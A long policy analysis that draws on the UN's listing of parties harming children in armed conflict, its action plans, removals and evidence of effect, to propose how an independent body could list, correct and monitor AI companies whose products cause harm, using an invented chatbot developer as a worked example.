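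A right of reply is the safeguard most likely to have made matters worse. It would have answered Mouallimi's complaint about the lack of consultation, and might have exposed any real errors in the figures. But 60 days' notice would also have given Saudi Arabia time to threaten to cut aid before the public knew about the listing. The coalition might then have been kept off the list entirely, as Israeli forces were in 2015. In 2016, Ban reversed the listing publicly, and the resulting outcry led him to explain why.

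A fair process still needs a right of reply, because companies sometimes have evidence that investigators lack. The risk of pressure is smaller if companies have to reply in writing to the investigators and the panel refuses private meetings about pending cases. The panel should record every approach from a company or government and publish that record with the list. It could also give an outside auditor a sealed copy of the draft list before sending any notices. The auditor would later report how many names had been removed and whether the panel had given a valid reason for each removal.

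Protected funding needs careful design, because protecting only the budget of the Special Representative's office would not have helped in 2016. The threat was to food and shelter for children in several countries, so Ban would have faced the same choice even if the office had held ten years' funding in reserve. An AI body would be safer if it ran no aid programmes and did not belong to an organisation that did. If it had to sit within the UN, the separate panel would matter even more.

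The reporting system's budget would still need protection from the kind of retaliation the United States may have used in 2026. Governments could pay several years in advance, with each limited to 10 per cent of the budget. A reserve equal to one year's budget could then replace the largest donor's contributions for ten years. The limit would be hard to keep if only a few governments wanted to contribute. Legally required contributions would not solve the problem either. The UN depends on them and is short of cash because members pay late or not at all.

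### What leverage AI companies and their governments would have

AI companies' main leverage over an AI body would be their control of evidence. They cannot veto a Secretary-General's appointment, and few of them fund food aid, but a developer that expected to be listed could stop giving investigators access to its logs and persuade other companies to leave the confidential learning channel. This threat would matter less if the body could build more cases from other sources, such as hospital records.

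Companies could also use their products as leverage. Investigators will probably need AI to search millions of transcripts, and governments and aid agencies increasingly rely on the same few suppliers. METR used Anthropic's models for free when it studied the company. An AI body should pay the normal price and be able to switch suppliers. Otherwise, a company about to be listed could withdraw the tools it provides.

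An AI reporting body would also be more exposed to lawsuits than the UN mechanism. An armed group in the Sahel will not sue over being listed, but a large company might ask a court to stop publication or claim damages for lost sales. The UN has legal immunity in its member states. Without such immunity, a new body could spend its whole budget defending one listing, even if it eventually won. Wealthy companies could also hire its investigators, so staff should agree that for a few years after leaving, they will not work for any company they have investigated.

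The companies' home governments would probably threaten the independence of listing decisions more than the companies themselves. Most leading AI developers are based in the United States or China, both permanent members of the Security Council. If the Secretary-General decided which AI companies to list, either government could block a second term. Either could also cite national security to forbid its companies to hand over evidence, or refuse visas to investigators.

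In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reasons included her letters accusing American companies of contributing to human rights violations. Members of an AI panel could face the same treatment, which can stop a person from using banks and travelling. The governments supporting the panel would need to promise members legal and financial help before anyone joined.

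Rivalry between the American and Chinese governments could help or hurt the body. Each would probably welcome a listing of the other's companies and call a listing of its own biased. The panel might be tempted to list one American and one Chinese company at a time to appear neutral, which would be unfair to any company listed only to balance another. If the counts were public, each government could check whether the panel had applied the same threshold to the other's companies.

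## Negotiating corrective plans and removal from the list

A party leaves the UN list by ending its violations and carrying out an action plan, except in cases of technical delisting or removal under political pressure. An AI reporting body could use the same kind of agreement, but it would need stricter tests, because a year without incidents is often weak evidence that a company has repaired its system.

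### The 2010 removal rules

The Secretary-General set out the rules for removal in paragraphs 178 to 180 of the 2010 annual report. A party must complete its action plan, and the UN must verify that for a full reporting cycle the party committed none of the violations for which it is listed. The Secretary-General can list the party again if it denies the UN access during the next cycle or if the violations resume.

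In practice the Secretary-General can stop listing a party for one violation and keep listing it for another. The Congolese army's listing for recruitment ended in 2017, according to a United Nations page on action plans, but the army was still listed for sexual violence in 2026.

An action plan has seven required elements, each of which guards against a particular way of breaking the promise.

| Element | What the party must do | Failure it guards against |
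|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stop the violations | Signing a plan to gain time and carrying on as before |
| Command orders | Forbid the violation through the chain of command and threaten punishment | Local commanders who never hear of the promise, or say they didn't |
| Cooperation | Agree how it will work with the UN on individual cases | A fresh negotiation over every child |
| Access | Open bases, camps and recruitment centres to monitors | Hidden children; a party that certifies its own compliance |
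| Accountability | Punish perpetrators and let the UN verify this | Orders that nobody is afraid to break |
| Prevention strategy | Introduce lasting measures, such as age checks and training | New violations once attention moves elsewhere |
| Senior focal point | Make one high-ranking officer responsible for the plan | Several ministries, each waiting for another to act |

### Chad: removed in 2014

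Chad's army signed its plan on 15 June 2011, after two years of negotiation. Progress was slow after that. The UN mission that had helped secure the agreement had already left, and the plan reportedly gave tasks to UN agencies, NGOs and ministries without arranging funding, according to Watchlist on Children and Armed Conflict's *Action plans to prevent and end violations against children* (2013). The army enlisted about 30 children in 2012.

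In early 2013 Chad sent about 2,000 soldiers to Mali with an African force that was due to become a UN peacekeeping mission. This made the army's place on a UN list embarrassing for both Chad and the UN, and the government's priorities changed. Special Representative Leila Zerrougui visited in May, and the government adopted a ten-point road map with deadlines. The soldiers joined the UN mission on 1 July, and Chad had until 31 October to complete at least five of the short-term measures. *Briefing on the status of implementation of the June 2011 Action Plan* (2014), by the London-based NGO Child Soldiers International, found no public statement of what would happen if Chad missed that date.

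The government then acted quickly:

- **August to October 2013:** joint government and UN teams checked the ages of about 3,800 troops in all eight military zones and found nobody under 18.
- **October 2013:** a presidential directive confirmed 18 as the minimum age for recruitment, set up age checks and threatened penalties.
- **By the end of 2013:** each zone had a child protection unit, and trainers had taught 266 soldiers and officers about the rules.
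- **February 2014:** a presidential decree made it a crime to recruit or use children.

In its 2014 annual report, the United Nations recorded no new child recruitment by Chad's army in 2013, and the Secretary-General removed the army from the list. Zerrougui later wrote in IPS's *A Year of Progress for “Children, Not Soldiers”* that Chad had completed every measure in its plan.

Child Soldiers International had advised against removal two months before the report. Military officials had found 14 children at a training centre in the spring of 2013, including some from a rebel group whose fighters had joined the army. During the screening, teams also saw about a dozen children making tea and polishing boots for soldiers, which the UN counts as use of children. Nobody had effectively investigated any of the recruitment reported in 2012 and 2013, so the accountability element was missing.

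The screening covered only about a tenth of Chad's forces. If ten children had been spread evenly through the army, a random tenth of the troops would have included none of them about 35 per cent of the time. With 30 children, the figure falls to 4 per cent. The screening also left out many troops at the borders and abroad, so the sample was not random.

Removing Chad's army from the list was probably premature under the wording of the 2010 rules. A case study by the ICRC, the Red Cross body concerned with the law of war, records that when Chad signed, the Special Representative of the time had promised removal for "a complete and durable halt". Still, the army was not on the 2026 list. The reforms may have lasted, or fewer people may have been looking for violations, since the UN can close its monitoring mechanism in a country once no party there is listed.

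### Myanmar: removed in 2020 and listed again

On 27 June 2012, Myanmar's army signed a plan to end child recruitment. It released more than 400 children in one year, according to Zerrougui's article. A 2019 law made the six grave violations crimes in the country. In June 2020, the Secretary-General removed the army from the list for recruitment and use. The Myanmar National Human Rights Commission (2020) reported that the UN based this decision on a continued significant decrease in recruitment, ongoing prosecutions, and an agreement to keep tracing and releasing children from earlier cases.

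The violations had decreased but not stopped. In the same annual report, the UN attributed eight new recruitments and 197 cases of use to the army in 2019. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued in an open letter that the removal violated the 2010 criteria, and it was right on the wording of those criteria. The best defence of the removal is that eight new recruits was a large improvement and the army needed some reward for it. But the UN could have acknowledged the improvement in the report's text and kept the army on the list for another year.

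New evidence soon made the decision look worse. The United Nations' *Children and armed conflict in Myanmar* (2020), published in December, reported that the UN had verified the army's recruitment or use of 302 boys in the first half of that year. The Secretary-General had therefore removed the army from the list on the basis of figures for 2019 while it was using children on a larger scale. In November, Radio Free Asia (2020) reported that Human Rights Watch wanted the army relisted after the army allegedly used children as human shields. The UN's task force in the country called for an investigation.

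The army is now back on the list for recruiting and using children. The United Nations attributed 138 of the 284 children recruited or used in Myanmar in 2025 to the army and its allied forces. It was also still asking the army to fully carry out the 2012 plan. The 2021 coup and the war that followed probably explain much of the later recruitment, but they cannot explain the 302 boys.

An AI body should check the most recent evidence on the day it decides on a removal, instead of relying on figures for the previous calendar year. It should also note that Myanmar's plan covers only the recruitment and use of children. The UN attributed 962 of the 1,227 children killed or maimed in 2025 to the same forces, and was still asking for a plan on killing and maiming.

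### Governments that block contact

An armed group has to meet UN officials to agree a plan, and some governments have prevented this. According to Watchlist on Children and Armed Conflict, Colombia and Myanmar had generally ruled out such negotiations by 2013. Those two countries had 14 of the roughly 120 armed groups that the UN had ever listed. Adding Sudan, where the government did not formally object but made contact politically difficult, brings the share to 28 per cent. Two groups in Myanmar had wanted to sign plans. One of the country's armed groups, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, signed one in November 2020.

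Armed groups that are blocked from negotiating plans with the UN stay on the list partly because of their enemy's decision. Some have written their own plans instead. Sudan's Justice and Equality Movement published one on its website in September 2012 without a UN signature, and the UN now includes it among the action plans on the UN's own site. But the UN rejected a similar document from communist rebels in the Philippines because it fell short of international standards.

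The same thing could happen to an AI company if its government forbade it to sign an agreement with an international body on grounds of national security. The company could publish its own corrective plan, and the body could judge that plan by the same seven elements. The body would still need evidence that the plan had worked. If the government blocked that evidence too, the body should say so beside the company's name, so that readers do not mistake the obstruction for the company's refusal.

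### Confidential plans and missed deadlines

The UN does not publish an action plan unless the party chooses to make it public. Myanmar's plan reportedly required the signatories to make its contents known within two weeks. Ten months later they had not publicized it widely. In July 2012 a civil society representative told the Security Council that villagers could use the plan to confront soldiers who broke it, but only if everyone understood its terms.

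Confidentiality is useful during negotiations, because officials may admit problems in private that they would deny in public. Once a party has signed a plan, confidentiality mainly protects it from people who might notice a breach. An AI body should publish each signed plan, with its deadlines and results. It should withhold security flaws that the company has not yet fixed, and the test questions, because a developer could train its model to pass them.

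Missing a deadline has rarely had consequences. Watchlist looked at six parties' plans and found no direct consequences for non-compliance in any of them. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines had its plan extended from 12 to 24 months, then let it expire in July 2011. Some of Watchlist's interviewees thought the UN had missed an opportunity to respond. The UN removed the group from the list in 2017. A corrective plan for AI should state the consequences of missing a deadline.

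### A model plan for an AI developer

Tarnbrook is an invented company whose health chatbot has 500,000 users. A filter is supposed to block advice to exceed a medicine's maximum safe dose, but often fails in long conversations. In one year, investigators verified four cases in which this failure put someone in hospital. The AI body notified Tarnbrook, which changed nothing, and four more cases followed the next year. At eight incidents per million users a year, Tarnbrook exceeds the illustrative threshold for listing.

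The deadlines below run from the day Tarnbrook signs. The AI body chooses the testing laboratory. Tarnbrook pays the laboratory a fixed fee, so that the plan does not stall for lack of money as Chad's did.

| Element | What Tarnbrook must do | Measurable test | Deadline | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stop the chatbot giving doses until the filter works | No doses given in 500 test conversations; before doses return, no unsafe dose in 3,000 new long conversations | 7 days to stop; 90 days to repair | Testing laboratory |
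| Command orders | Have the chief executive forbid any release that fails the dose test | The release software blocks a deliberately faulty trial version | 14 days | AI body's investigators, watching the trial |
| Cooperation | Report every suspected dose injury within 72 hours | At least 95 per cent of complaints in a sample reached the AI body on time | 14 days, then checked every quarter | AI body's investigators, using hospital and user reports |
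| Access | Give investigators the relevant logs, the preserved faulty version and an account for unannounced tests | Records arrive within 5 working days of each request | 30 days | AI body's investigators |
| Accountability | Establish who knew about the fault after the first notice, and why nobody repaired it | A published account covers all eight incidents, with dates and job titles | 120 days | Outside investigator appointed by the AI body |
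| Prevention strategy | Test every new version in long conversations before release | Two successive versions pass with new test questions | 180 days | Testing laboratory |
| Senior focal point | Name an executive who can stop a release without anyone's permission | The executive stops a release in an unannounced drill | 7 days to name; 30 days for the drill | AI body's investigators |

A developer can carry out the halt much faster than an army can, because it can switch off a feature for every user at once. While the feature is off, some people will go without correct advice about their medicines. The 90-day limit is meant to keep that period short.

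If the filter produces no unsafe dose in 3,000 conversations, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Suppose Tarnbrook's users have 20,000 long conversations about doses each year, the old filter failed in one in 50 of them, and one unsafe answer in 100 puts someone in hospital. The old filter would then produce 400 unsafe answers and four hospital cases a year. A filter that failed in one in 1,000 would produce 20 unsafe answers a year and, on average, one hospital case every five years. These estimates depend on the test conversations resembling real ones, so the laboratory should base the test conversations on Tarnbrook's logs, with personal details removed.

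Accountability needs the most adaptation. A soldier who recruits a child has committed a crime, but an engineer who wrote a weak filter has usually made a mistake. Punishing the engineer would teach colleagues to hide faults, so Tarnbrook should discipline people only if they concealed the danger or ignored a clear warning. The UN's record on accountability is poor. In Nepal, the Maoists completed their plan and left the list, but by 2013 no court had convicted anyone for recruiting children.

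If Tarnbrook missed a deadline, the AI body would publish that fact within 14 days. After a second missed deadline, it would ask national regulators to consider suspending the chatbot's medical functions, and the quiet period required for removal would restart.

### Why a quiet year is weak evidence

The number of incidents varies by chance from year to year. If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of a year with none as e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the expected number per year.

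| Verified incidents expected in a year | Chance of a quiet year if nothing has changed | Quiet time needed before that chance falls to 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 per cent | 9 months |
| 2 | 14 per cent | 18 months |
| 1 | 37 per cent | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 61 per cent | 6 years |

Tarnbrook was expected to have four incidents, so a year without any is fairly good evidence that something has changed. For a company that averages one incident every two years, it is almost no evidence, because about six in ten such companies would have a year without incidents even if they repaired nothing.

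The UN's rule of one reporting cycle suits armies better because their violation counts are larger. If an army recruits 100 children one year, a count of zero the next year will not be due to luck, although the army may be hiding children from monitors.

Even the 2 per cent figure for Tarnbrook assumes that reporting stays the same. If a hospital network that supplied half the cases stopped sending reports, the expected number of verified incidents would fall from four to two, and the chance of a quiet year would rise to 14 per cent. It is also safer to base the expected number on an average over several years than on the year that led to the listing. The AI body lists companies after bad years, some of which were partly bad luck, so that year will tend to exaggerate the company's normal rate.

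The required quiet time is roughly three divided by the expected number of incidents a year. Requiring all of it before removal would be unfair to companies with rare failures. A company with 0.5 expected incidents a year that repaired its system in a month could spend six years on the list, and would have little reason to hurry. The AI body should therefore remove a company once it has completed its plan, passed the direct tests and had one quiet year. The duty to give access would then continue until the full quiet time had passed, or for one year after removal if that was longer. For Tarnbrook this means one more year. The company with 0.5 expected incidents a year would remain under monitoring for about five years after leaving the list.

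The body also has to decide what counts as stopping the harm. An army can order its officers to recruit no children, but a developer cannot guarantee that a filter will never fail. A lower failure rate may be the most that anyone can reasonably ask, but the plan should set the acceptable rate before the results come in, because the UN removed Myanmar's army from the list on the basis of a vague "significant decrease". If Tarnbrook met its target of one case every five years, it would still have about a 33 per cent chance of at least one case in any two-year period, but only a 6 per cent chance of two or more. During monitoring, one new case from the same fault should lead to an immediate retest, and a second within two years should lead to relisting.

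### When the listed model is replaced

A developer may replace its model several times before the monitoring ends. Suppose Tarnbrook runs its repaired model for three months without an incident and then releases a new one. Even if the old fault were still present, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no incidents in those three months, so the result is weak evidence about the repaired model and even weaker evidence about the new one.

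Each replacement should therefore pass the 3,000-conversation test, with new questions, before release. If it passes, the count of quiet months can continue, because the company has shown that the safeguard still works after the change. If Tarnbrook releases a model that has not passed, the count should restart. If it withdraws the chatbot, the count should pause, because months without users are not evidence that the repair works.

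The plan also has to stay in force after a change of owner. The opposition Syrian National Army signed an action plan with the UN in June 2024 and joined the government forces in May 2025. Its listing passed to those forces, but their entry in the 2026 annexes is not marked as having an action plan, and the UN is asking the new government to adopt one. An AI company could lose a year of corrective work in the same way if a buyer had to negotiate a new plan. Tarnbrook's plan should apply to the dose filter in any later model and bind whoever owns the product.

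## Judging whether listing changes behaviour

The UN list has probably helped to stop several government forces, and a few armed groups that were already making peace, from recruiting children. There is much less evidence that it has reduced killing. No study has separated the effect of listing from the effects of everything else happening in these wars. An AI reporting body could learn more about its own effect, but only if it started collecting the right data before it listed anyone.

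### Twelve parties out of how many?

The United Nations counts 38 action plans since the mandate began, 11 with government forces and 27 with armed groups. Twelve parties, or 32 per cent of the plans, complied fully and left the list. This is not a success rate for listing, mainly because it leaves out every listed party that never signed a plan. It also counts 21 plans that were still under way according to a United Nations (2024) summary, four that the UN replaced with consolidated plans, and some whose signatories ceased to exist.

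The share changes a great deal with the denominator. The number of signatories below comes from Blume and Holmes, in *Beyond Compliance Symposium*.

| Compared with | Complied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 plans | 12 | 32 per cent |
| The 34 plans that the UN did not replace | 12 | 35 per cent |
| The 31 parties that signed | 12 | 39 per cent |
| The roughly 120 armed groups that the UN had listed by 2013 | 9 | At most 8 per cent |

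Three of the 12 were the state forces of Chad, Sudan and Uganda. Five of the nine armed groups were in Côte d'Ivoire, so more than a third of the successes came from one conflict. Six of the nine sided with their governments: four Ivorian militias, a Nigerian militia that fights alongside the army, and a breakaway faction of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. The other three were Côte d'Ivoire's Forces Nouvelles, Nepal's Maoists and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) in the Philippines, and all had signed peace agreements before they left the list. No rebel group has yet completed a plan while still at war with its government.

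Half of the parties that complied left the list within about two years of signing, and all except the MILF left within four. By contrast, the Sudan Liberation Army-Minni Minawi signed in 2007 and is still listed for recruiting children.

In the 2026 annexes, action plans and similar commitments are much more common among state forces (5 of 9 entries) than among armed groups (15 of 67). None of the entries for groups linked to al-Qaida or Islamic State is marked as having a plan. The 76 entries contain 70 different names, as some names appear more than once.

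Removals are also hard to interpret. The Eminent Persons Group examined 21 removals made from 2011 to 2020. In 12 cases the party had ceased to exist or joined another force, twice as many as the six in which it had met the UN's criteria. The remaining three are probably the removals of the Saudi-led coalition and Myanmar's army that Watchlist on Children and Armed Conflict reported as premature. The UN's page on action plans also shows six removals for compliance in that decade, counting the Congolese army's removal for recruitment alone. Those six include the disputed removal of Chad's army.

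### Eight governments since 2014

The record looks better for governments that recruited children. In March 2014 the Special Representative and UNICEF launched "Children, Not Soldiers", a campaign aimed at the eight governments whose forces were then listed. Six had already signed plans to end child recruitment, and by the end of 2016 all eight had, according to Security Council Report.

Twelve years after the launch, the UN still lists two of the eight government forces for recruiting children, those of Myanmar and South Sudan. It no longer lists those of Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia, Sudan or Yemen for it, and the Afghan government's forces collapsed in 2021. Five out of eight is encouraging, but it overstates the progress. The UN expressed concern in 2026 about the number of children in Sudan's army, and Yemen's forces and their allies were still recruiting or using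 children in 2025.

In Afghanistan, a plan visibly changed police recruitment. Officials set up child protection units in 21 police recruitment centres, where staff checked applicants' ages and turned away 1,300 children. Some of those children may have joined the Afghan Local Police, whose recruitment had little oversight. These refusals are still better evidence than a national total, because they connect the plan to decisions about individual children.

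State forces have changed much less in how they fight. Of the nine state entries in 2026, three are for recruiting children and eight are for killing or maiming them. An army can usually replace a 15-year-old recruit with an adult, but to stop shelling towns it has to fight differently. The UN has also agreed far fewer action plans against killing. By late 2017 there was only one, with Somalia.

Recent totals fit this explanation. The UN verified the recruitment or use of 7,622 children in 2022 and 6,607 in 2025, a fall of 13 per cent. Over the same period, the number of children killed or maimed rose by 65 per cent, from 8,631 to 14,224. Incidents of denial of humanitarian access, which cannot lead to listing, rose by 112 per cent. The war in Gaza accounts for much of both increases, so the comparison does not show whether listing had an effect.

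For AI, this suggests that a list would work best against harms that a company can end cheaply, such as those caused by a missing age check. It would probably do less about harms that come from the product's main source of income, such as those caused by a companion chatbot that keeps lonely users talking for hours.

### Why the parties complied

In 2017 Security Council Report compared several successful cases and found that parties acted when protecting children served their other interests. Chad, for example, wanted to supply UN peacekeepers. The MILF signed its plan in 2009 but showed renewed interest only after its peace agreement with the Philippine government in March 2014. In Côte d'Ivoire, the UN could identify the leaders of the armed groups and had peacekeepers there to talk to them. The Security Council's Working Group also recommended sanctions on individual recruiters in February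 2007, and the UN removed the five groups from the list later that year.

Uganda had been in talks with the UN for three years. The Working Group, unusually, asked for a follow-up report on whether Uganda had carried out the group's recommendations. Uganda left the list around the time it joined the Security Council for 2009 and 2010, when being on the Council's own list would have been awkward.

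These explanations are plausible, but Security Council Report chose cases that had succeeded. Some other parties also had peace talks or faced possible sanctions but did not comply. Researchers would have to include those failures to find out how much such incentives matter. In its shorter account, *In Hindsight*, the organisation judged that naming had been "significantly less successful" with armed groups than with other parties.

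### Consequences beyond publicity

Listing leads to more scrutiny by the Working Group, but that scrutiny can be slow. The group adopted 56 sets of conclusions between 2006 and October 2017. It adopted 18 in 2007 and 2008 but only four in 2015 and 2016, partly because of political divisions and partly because its chair was slow to produce drafts. Its conclusions on Afghanistan took eight months. By 2017, four or five years typically passed between the Secretary-General's reports on the same country.

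Sanctions are rarer. The Security Council has frozen the assets of some commanders and banned them from travelling, partly for recruiting children, mostly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But Security Council Report noted in 2017 that the Working Group had not used sanctions for a long time and had only held joint meetings with the committees that run sanctions on Yemen, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. The Council has no sanctions committee for Myanmar, Israel or Ukraine, although the UN lists state forces for their conduct in all three.

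A ban on supplying peacekeepers may have more influence on some governments. Countries receive money and prestige for sending troops, and the Secretary-General has promised not to accept troops from listed government forces. The ban follows from the listing, so it does not require a new Security Council vote for each case.

National laws can add to the pressure. The US Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008 restricts military aid to governments that the State Department identifies as recruiting or using child soldiers. The president can waive the restriction in the national interest, and in 2010, the first year it applied, Barack Obama waived it for four of the six governments on the American list. In 2012 the United States withheld part of its military aid to Congo, which signed its action plan that October. The timing suggests that losing aid influenced Congo's decision, though it was already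 negotiating with the UN.

Penalties can also make matters worse. *A Call to Arms*, a 2026 study of 187 rebel groups active between 1989 and 2011, found that groups in countries under sanctions were more likely to use child soldiers. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated probability was 95.4 per cent with sanctions and 88.0 per cent without. The study attributes this to sanctions impoverishing families, which makes children easier to recruit, and leaving rebels short of money and weapons, which makes cheap recruits more attractive.

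This finding is weaker than it appears. The researchers recorded whether anyone had imposed sanctions on the country during the conflict, not whether the sanctions targeted the rebel group or came before it recruited children. Governments also tend to impose sanctions in the worst wars. When the researchers separated the types of sanction, only those on arms and military aid were linked to child soldiers, and that link was less robust when they compared more closely matched conflicts. The study's main example is the Angolan rebel group UNITA, which abducted more children as UN sanctions tightened in the 1990s. But Angola had returned to full-scale war shortly before the first sanctions, so it is hard to tell whether the sanctions or the war contributed more to the rise in abductions.

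The study still points to a risk that an AI body should watch for. A small developer that lost customers after a listing might dismiss its safety staff to save money.

### What the academic studies measured

*When do rebels sign agreements with the United Nations* examined 120 rebel groups that had used child soldiers, ten of which signed action plans between 2000 and 2015. Groups were more likely to sign if they controlled territory, had a peace agreement, and faced a government with a history of coups or short-lived leaders. Controlling territory made a clear difference only where the government was insecure. The study argues that insecure governments let the UN talk to rebels because they hope the rebels will lose fighters, and that rebels who govern civilians sign because they want to look legitimate.

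Ten signings are very few for this kind of analysis. The fullest model estimates the effects of 14 factors from 1,152 yearly observations, which include nine signings. Its estimate for the effect of controlling territory is about 9.9 percentage points, which is hard to take literally when signings occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of the observations. The study also counts four signers in Côte d'Ivoire in 2005, but the UN's page records one plan there that year, so there may have been only about seven independent decisions to explain.

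Peacekeepers may also help bring rebels to an agreement. *Reforming Rebels* (Jo and Yi, 2019) argued that the UN's existing capacity in a country is a condition for agreement. *When do rebels sign agreements* found no such benefit from more UNICEF staff, though staff numbers are a crude measure of whether anyone can reach a rebel commander.

Neither study tested whether groups used fewer children after signing. The closest evidence is earlier research, cited in *When do rebels sign agreements*, in which armed groups reduced their use of antipersonnel mines after signing pledges with Geneva Call, a Swiss non-governmental organisation.

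*Blacklisted Rebels* (2019), a dissertation at the University of Notre Dame, followed groups that the UN listed between 2002 and 2018. It divided the process into four stages: violating children's rights, being listed, signing a plan and complying with it. It argues that groups consider their legitimacy at home and abroad at every stage. It also argues that the UN is more likely to list a group when the host government wants it listed. If so, listed groups differ from unlisted ones before the UN acts, and listing may not be the cause of a later difference in their behaviour.

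Other assessments disagree about how much listing achieves. Blume and Holmes describe some studies that found no convincing causal link and others that found better compliance by states but not by armed groups. They also cite research by Watchlist showing fewer violations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Philippines after listing and action plans, although the Philippine peace agreement came in the same period. Sustainable Security's *Lost Generations* (2016) found little empirical evidence that naming changed even governments' behaviour. It suggested that separatist rebels might be an exception among armed groups, presumably because they hope other countries will recognise them. *When do rebels sign agreements* found no clear evidence that separatists signed more often, perhaps because the governments they were fighting kept the UN away.

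### Releases, record violations and the missing comparison

Neither the number of children released nor the number who suffered violations shows whether listing works. The UN and its supporters often point out that armed forces and groups have released more than 200,000 children since the mandate began, and critics can reply that a record number of children suffered violations in 2025.

Many children would have left armed groups anyway. Some escape, some turn 18, and many go home when a war ends. In Nigeria, the UN verified the abduction of 1,250 children in 2025, nearly all by two jihadist groups without action plans, and 1,223 of them regained their freedom. Releases can also be high because recruitment was high. And release totals don't account for children who leave one group and may later join another.

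The record number of violations is equally poor evidence that listing has failed. New wars in crowded cities could have raised the total even if listing had made every listed party behave somewhat better. A country's first listing also brings formal monitoring (Watchlist, 2024), so the UN may verify more violations simply because it has begun to search harder.

Researchers need a comparison group of similar parties that the UN did not list. The omissions that the Eminent Persons Group criticised could provide one. For example, researchers could compare Al-Shabaab with Somalia's army on sexual violence. But an army and a jihadist group differ in many other ways, and the parties that escaped listing often had powerful allies.

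An AI body that compared companies only before and after listing could easily mistake chance for an effect of listing. Suppose 100 equally safe companies average three incidents a year, and the body lists any company that has six or more in a year. By chance alone, about eight companies would be listed in the first year, and they would average 6.6 incidents each. The next year they would average three. The body could report that incidents at listed companies had fallen by 55 per cent, although no company had changed its behaviour.

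### Public ratings of states and companies

Research on other public ratings suggests when reputation matters. *Politics by Number* (Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, 2015) examines the US State Department's report on human trafficking, which places countries in tiers. It found that countries were more likely to criminalise trafficking once the report covered them, and that poor grades increased the pressure to do so. The grades come out every year, so a government can improve its position quickly, and its citizens can compare it with its neighbours.

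However, a government can pass a law without enforcing it, so this result does not show that fewer people were trafficked. Countries in the lowest tier can also lose some American aid, so Kelley and Simmons studied reputational pressure combined with a financial threat. That is closer to Chad's situation than to that of an armed group with no foreign income to lose.

Governments also have a reason to interfere with ratings that influence them. In 2021 the World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking of countries' business rules after investigators found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia and other countries.

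The best evidence about companies comes from American workplace safety. In 2009 the federal safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off. Employers just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise much alike, so they could be compared fairly. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that a press release about one workplace led others to improve their compliance and have fewer injuries. The same improvement in compliance would have taken 210 extra inspections. An AI list might likewise change the companies that read it more than those it names. But American employers knew that an inspector could visit and fine them, and an AI body might not have that power.

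Research on restaurant hygiene grades shows how an unrelated event can make a public rating look effective. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) found that an earlier salmonella outbreak in Southern California had distorted the comparison. After allowing for it, they found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

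### Which AI organisations would respond

The parties that complied usually had leaders the UN could find, something valuable to gain, and a violation they could stop without great loss. Only some AI organisations are in a similar position. The table is a judgement based on those cases and has not been tested.

| Party in the UN system | What seems to have mattered | Similar AI organisation | Likely response to listing |
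|---|---|---|---|
| Chad's army | A valued role in UN peacekeeping | A developer that sells to hospitals, banks or governments | Strong, if buyers check the list |
| Ivorian pro-government militias | Identifiable leaders; a UN presence; possible sanctions | A small company that adapts models for a large customer | Strong, if the customer objects |
| The MILF | A peace agreement | A company trying to regain trust after a scandal | Moderate, and dependent on timing |
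| Israeli and Russian forces | Military aims; protection from a Council veto | A defence supplier or security agency | Weak |
| Islamic State affiliates | Little interest in UN approval | An anonymous maker of apps for sexual images or fraud | Very weak |

The largest chatbot companies fall in between. They care about business customers, investors and regulators, but millions of individual users may keep using a familiar product whatever its record. A dominant company could also have its home government's support. The AI body would therefore have more influence if hospitals and public agencies agreed to consult the list before buying.

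### Measuring the effect of an AI list

The AI body should collect data for at least a year before publishing its first list, because nobody can reconstruct a reliable baseline later. It should record the following for every organisation above a low threshold, listed or not.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Verified incidents, by the date of the harm | To compare conduct before and after listing |
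| Users and hours of use for each product, every month | To separate a safer product from a less popular one |
| Investigators' hours and the number of reporting partners | To detect when a count rises because of closer scrutiny |
| How far the organisation was above or below the listing threshold | To compare organisations just above it with those just below |
| Dates of the private notice, listing, corrective plan and removal | To see whether companies act on the notice, before any publicity |
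| Lawsuits, regulators' orders, lost contracts and changes of ownership | To identify other reasons for a change |
| The reason for each removal | To separate repairs from mergers, withdrawn products and errors |
| Incidents for at least three years after removal | To find out whether the improvement lasts |
| Results of identical safety tests on all the products, every quarter | To measure safety without relying on incident reports |

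Sources can disagree even on basic dates. According to the UN's page, Uganda signed its plan in August 2007 and left the list in 2008, but Security Council Report dates the plan to January 2009 and the removal to 2009. If behaviour changed between those two signing dates, a researcher could not tell from these records whether the change came before or after the signature.

The quarterly tests are the most important item, because serious incidents may be too rare to show any effect. Suppose the body lists 20 companies and compares them with 20 similar unlisted ones. If each would normally have four incidents a year and listing halves that number, the unlisted companies would have about 80 incidents in a year and the listed ones about 40. Chance would be very unlikely to explain that gap. If each would normally have one incident every two years, the totals would be about ten and five. Even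 if listing had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the listed companies' favour about 16 per cent of the time. A test with thousands of conversations could detect the same improvement in a single quarter. The body would have to keep the questions secret and use the same number for every company.

Comparing companies just above and just below the listing threshold would be fairer than comparing listed companies with the whole industry. It would work only if the body applied the threshold consistently and companies could not easily manipulate which side they fell on. If the body had a backlog of ten cases of similar severity and enough staff for five, it could also choose by lottery which five to investigate first and compare the two groups until it reached the rest. It should not delay any case in which people remain in danger.

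If a listing also frightened unlisted competitors into improving, as Johnson's findings suggest it might, listed and unlisted companies would look similar and the list would seem to have no effect. The baseline year would help to reveal this, as would tracking a harm that the body monitors but does not yet use as a ground for listing. If listable harms fell across the industry while the other harm stayed the same, the list would be a likely cause. If the other harm rose, companies might have moved their safety staff to work on the harms that could get them listed.

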